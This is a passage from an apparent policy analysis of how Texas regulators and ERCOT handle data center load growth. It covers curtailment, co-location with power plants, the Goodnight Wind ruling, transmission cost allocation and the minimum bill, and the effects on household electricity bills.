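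Backup batteries usually last only the few minutes until generators start. A 500 MW site would need 500 MWh of storage to cut its grid use by a quarter for four hours, and 1,750 MWh to do the same for a 14-hour winter night. Generators can run for as long as they have fuel, but SB6 doesn't override limits on their emissions. Another 2025 law, Senate Bill 2321, lets the state environmental agency waive enforcement if ERCOT says it needs more generation to deal with an emergency.

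Cost is a bigger obstacle to cutting back than technology. If an AI site earns $2,000 from each megawatt-hour of computing, it gains by shutting down only when power costs more than that. The real-time price peaked at $378 on July 22, the day of the demand record. Crypto mines earn much less per megawatt-hour, so they shut down at lower prices.

Large customers voluntarily cut about 4.3 GW in 2025 during the hours that set their transmission charges. Crypto mines probably accounted for much of that, and AI developers may be less willing to cut back. The developer Crusoe told the PUCT this year that shutting down an AI site within 30 minutes could damage servers and lose data, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026). Crusoe was trying to avoid having to shut down completely. Cutting a quarter of a site's demand should be easier,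 because the operator can choose which work to stop.

### If data centers drop a quarter of their demand

If new data centers add 20 GW of demand by 2030, as Goldman assumed, and cut that demand by a quarter in the tightest hours, peak demand would be 5 GW lower than without the cuts. The table starts from the 2026 peak of 91.1 GW and assumes that effective capacity starts 15% above that peak and grows by 6% a year.

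| Other demand in 2030 | Demand growth per year, no cut | Demand growth per year, 5 GW cut | 2030 margin, no cut | 2030 margin, 5 GW cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8 GW (grows 2.3% a year) | 7.1% | 6.0% | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 107.3 GW (ERCOT's April baseline) | 8.7% | 7.6% | 3.9% | 8.1% |

If other demand grows slowly, the cut is enough to keep the reserve margin at its 2026 level. Under ERCOT's higher baseline, demand outgrows capacity even with the cut. To prevent that, data centers would have to drop about 12 GW, or 61% of their new demand.

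The cut matters most at 9 p.m., when the margin is thinner. With the lower baseline, demand at that hour would be about 111 GW in 2030, and existing plants plus signed projects would supply 113 GW. Cutting demand by 5 GW would raise the margin from 2% to 7%. Adding enough supply to do the same would take 5.4 GW of new gas turbines or 13 GW of batteries at ERCOT's July ratings.

Data centers would lose very little computing, because cutting a quarter of their demand for 40 hours a year would reduce their annual electricity use by only about 0.1%. But ERCOT can include the 5 GW in its plans only if a contract or rule makes the cut dependable. During a long freeze, the cut would also have to last all night, perhaps for several nights in a row.

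### Why a new plant differs from an existing one

A data center with its own power plant also puts less strain on the grid, but only if the plant is new. If a 500 MW data center opens and takes all the output of a neighboring 500 MW gas plant that had been supplying the grid, other customers lose 500 MW of supply. They are no worse off if the developer builds a new 500 MW plant for the site, as long as that plant is running.

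SB6 requires a review when a new large load, such as a data center, would share a connection with a plant that was on the grid before September 1, 2025. Sharing a connection lets the site subtract the plant's output from the data center's use, so it buys less from the grid. ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement, and the PUCT has 60 days to approve it, reject it or add conditions. McGinnis Lochridge's *Regulatory Considerations for Large Loads Co-Locating with Natural Gas Generation* describes exemptions for plants whose registration already included a large load when they started up and for plants that the data center's parent company mostly owned by January 1, 2025.

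By June 2026, the PUCT had approved two net-metering arrangements, according to ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026). One puts a 265 MW data center beside a 265.5 MW wind farm in Armstrong County, and the other puts a 760 MW data center beside a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. When ERCOT orders it, each data center has 30 minutes to cut its use or switch to backup generators, and the wind farm or gas plant beside it must send its full output to the grid.

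On July 29, ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas, showed state senators an example of such an arrangement as proof that ERCOT could still use existing plants to supply everyone else in an emergency. According to his slide, the same would not be true of a plant opening now with a data center beside it.

### Two data centers and one wind farm

The PUCT had applied that principle a few days earlier in a dispute over Goodnight Wind, the Armstrong County wind farm. Crusoe had proposed a second, 260 MW data center there with Google. The companies argued that they should only have to replace the 265.5 MW that the wind farm might withhold from the grid, and that the first data center's obligation already covered it. ERCOT wanted both data centers, which total about 525 MW, to shut down.

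Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 MW when an emergency begins. With both data centers running, the site takes 325 MW from the grid. If only the first shuts down, the second uses all 200 MW of wind power and takes another 60 MW from the grid. If both shut down, the grid gets the 200 MW.

The PUCT sided with ERCOT because the second data center would otherwise absorb the wind farm's output. The companies' objection had merit because a 260 MW data center elsewhere would put the same strain on the grid, and ERCOT couldn't necessarily order it to shut down so early. But ERCOT warned that developers could otherwise pair huge data centers with tiny power plants and protect most of their demand from cuts. Under the PUCT's decision, neither site adds to demand in an emergency, which is better for the reserve margin than an ordinary connection.

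The second data center isn't paid for shutting down and can't join programs that pay customers to reduce demand. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' warning "when practicable", and the PUCT will review the conditions in three to five years. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, told Utility Dive that such sites now essentially need enough backup power to run without the grid for a meaningful time, though he called this an untested assumption. Amazon and the power company Vistra have applied to put a data center beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. That case matters more for the evening margin, because a nuclear plant supplies power on calm nights.

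### How much on-site power could help

Bean (2026) reports in *Growing the U.S. Electricity System* that about a quarter of announced US data center projects include their own power, and that Texas has more than 40% of the proposed on-site capacity. If a quarter of the 20 GW in Texas ran entirely on new plants, demand on the grid would be 5 GW lower at all hours, including during a freeze.

The gain is smaller if those plants use equipment that would otherwise have gone to the grid. Bean reports that the wait for gas turbines averaged about five years in 2025. If a data center gets a turbine that a power company wanted, Texas has no more generation than before. Many developers are avoiding the wait with truck-mounted generators, converted aircraft engines and refurbished industrial turbines. Utilities don't usually buy such equipment, so it is more likely to add to total supply.

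On-site power costs more because the developer must pay for spare generators and a small private grid. If the site keeps a grid connection as backup, a plant failure can add hundreds of megawatts of demand when the grid's supply is tightest. White & Case describes an alternative that firmly caps how much a site with its own generation can draw from the grid. Sites with no grid connection generally fall outside ERCOT's process, as The Energy Mag explains, and they don't affect its reserve margin.

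### How Texas divides the cost of power lines

Texas shares the cost of high-voltage lines across the whole ERCOT grid. Each local utility pays according to its customers' demand at four moments, the highest peaks of June, July, August and September:

**Utility's share of the cost = its average demand at the four peaks ÷ ERCOT's average demand at the four peaks**

The result sets the next year's charges, which the utility passes on to its customers. A large customer can lower its bill by predicting the peaks and switching off during them. At an illustrative rate of $75,000 per MW a year, a data center that draws a steady 100 MW pays $7.5 million. If it switches off at all four peaks, it pays none of this charge, although it uses the lines for the rest of the year. The lines cost the same either way, so other customers pay its share.

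SB6 requires the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) to ensure these charges assign costs appropriately and to amend its rules by December 31, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report*. In May, PUCT staff outlined a minimum payment for some large users (Webb, 2026, *Texas regulators pitch grid cost revamp for data centers*). The full plan followed on July 9 in the PUCT's *Proposal for Publication* (2026).

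The proposal replaces the four summer peaks with twelve monthly ones. It also sets a minimum bill for customers covered by SB6's connection standards. They would pay for whichever is highest: their contracted peak demand, their highest draw in the past year, or their average demand at the twelve peaks. Billing would start as soon as the utility could supply the power, even if the data center hadn't opened, and would continue for at least 20 years.

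The table shows the yearly charge for a data center with a 100 MW contract, if the rate stays at $75,000 per MW.

| What the data center does | Four peaks | Twelve peaks | Proposed minimum bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws 100 MW all year | $7.5 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Switches off at the four summer peaks | $0 | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| Switches off at all twelve peaks | $0 | $0 | $7.5 million |
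| Never draws more than 40 MW | $3 million | $3 million | $7.5 million |

The minimum bill would also discourage inflated requests. A developer that needs 300 MW but contracts for 500 MW would pay an extra $15 million every year at this rate. Batch Zero requires only $10 million more in security for the extra 200 MW.

But the proposal would weaken one of the main reasons to cut back. New data centers would save nothing on transmission by switching off at the peak. Other large customers would save less, because each summer peak would count for a twelfth of their charge instead of a quarter. If all 4.3 GW of the cuts made in 2025 disappeared, the summer peak would rise by that amount, which is nearly the size of the 5 GW cut in the earlier example. The PUCT asked for comments on a minimum bill based partly on demand at the twelve peaks. That would keep part of the incentive but let data centers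 avoid some of the charge.

Large customers would also have to pay in cash for the lines and substation work that connect their sites to the network. The proposed definition of these costs doesn't include upgrades farther away, though the PUCT asked whether to add those that a batch study recommends for a particular customer. Without that change, all customers would still share the cost of the planned 765-kilovolt lines.

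### The governor's letter of June 10

Governor Abbott (2026) told the PUCT to make data centers pay "all of their electric infrastructure costs" and to ensure that connecting them reduces residential bills. He gave the PUCT until July 31 to start lowering households' transmission costs, and asked the PUCT and ERCOT for a joint memorandum by July 17. He also promised to work with the legislature to repeal sales tax exemptions for data centers, and to make them add generating capacity to the state as well as demand.

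Gleeson replied on July 17, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The Texas Tribune found that most of the policies he listed had begun before the letter, under SB6. The Office of the Texas Governor announced the reply in *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026), declaring that households "will not foot the bill" for the industry's growth. The transmission changes were then only a proposal. The announcement recommended laws on registration, reliability rules and foreign control, but not on taxes. The sales tax exemptions will remain unless the legislature, which meets in January 2027, repeals them.

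Abbott ordered the audit of data centers in August, but the PUCT softened its connection rules in September. DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026) reported that the PUCT dropped a nonrefundable connection fee and gave data centers more time to start drawing power. The PUCT had proposed a fee of $50,000 per MW, according to CSIS's *The Texas Energy Reference Design* (2026), and the PUCT's July plan would have used the money to reduce transmission charges. For 20 GW of data centers, the fee would have raised $1 billion, about 3% of the $33 billion cost of the 765-kilovolt network. Without the fee, any benefit to households depends more on the minimum bill.

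### Do data centers raise household bills?

In February 2026, Goldman analysts forecast that US consumer electricity inflation would reach 6% in 2026–27 and slow to 3% the following year (Rogelberg 2026, *Middle-class Americans are paying for the data center and AI boom*). They expected households in areas with many data centers to suffer more because power markets there would tighten more. Aging equipment, extreme weather and gas prices have also raised bills. In Texas, the Public Utility Commission found that large computing sites were creating pressure for new transmission lines, and that existing customers would pay more of the cost if the rules stayed the same (Texas Policy Research, *Texas PUC Responds to Abbott on Data Centers*).

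The opposite argument is that data centers spread fixed costs over more sales. Bean points out that Americans use less than half of the power system's capacity over the year, because utilities build it for rare peaks. A new customer that uses spare capacity helps pay for existing equipment. In *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 2*, Meyer, Kershaw and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that new demand need not raise rates for existing customers.

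For transmission, both claims follow from the same formula:

**Rate = (cost of existing lines + cost of new lines) ÷ (existing billed demand + new billed demand)**

Suppose existing lines cost $6 billion a year and customers pay for 80 GW of demand. The annual rate is then $75,000 per MW, or $300 for a home that uses 4 kW at the peak. The table shows the effect of adding 20 GW of data centers. Its higher cost for new lines assumes that customers pay 10% of the $33 billion network's price each year.

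| Yearly cost of new lines | New demand billed | Rate per MW | Yearly cost per home |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 GW | $70,000 | $280 |
| $3.3 billion | 20 GW | $93,000 | $372 |
| $3.3 billion | None | $116,250 | $465 |

Data centers reduce the rate only if the lines built for them cost less than $1.5 billion a year. At $3.3 billion a year, it would take 44 GW of new billed demand to keep the rate from rising. Data centers don't account for the whole increase, because the network also serves other growth. The advocacy group Life:Powered (2026) puts the cost of the West Texas part at nearly $14 billion and notes that it serves oil and gas as well as data centers.

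The last row applies if data centers avoid the peaks under the current rules, or if utilities build the lines and the data centers never open. The minimum bill would prevent the first problem. It would also prevent the second if developers can pay, but many may not be able to. Crusoe transferred the second Goodnight data center to a separate company, which keeps liabilities off Crusoe's balance sheet. If a company like that failed, Batch Zero's security of $50,000 per MW would cover eight months of a 20-year obligation at the illustrative rate.

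Switching to twelve peaks would save households only a little. REPAIR, a group of electricity retailers that supports changing the rates, estimated the saving at $16.73 a year per residential customer, or about $1.40 a month, in its *Comments of Retail Electric Providers for Affordable Innovative Rates*.

A small rise in the price of electricity could cancel out any saving on transmission. In the table's best case, a home saves $20 a year. If it uses 14 MWh a year, an increase of $1.43 per MWh in the average power price would offset that saving. This is less than 3% of the $53 to $55 per MWh that traders in May expected for the next few years.

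Texas's low wholesale prices in 2025 and the summer of 2026 suggest that data centers haven't yet raised power prices much. The cost of new transmission lines is the more immediate threat to household bills. If demand outgrows supply as Goldman expects, households will also pay more for power, and none of the proposed transmission rules would protect them from that.
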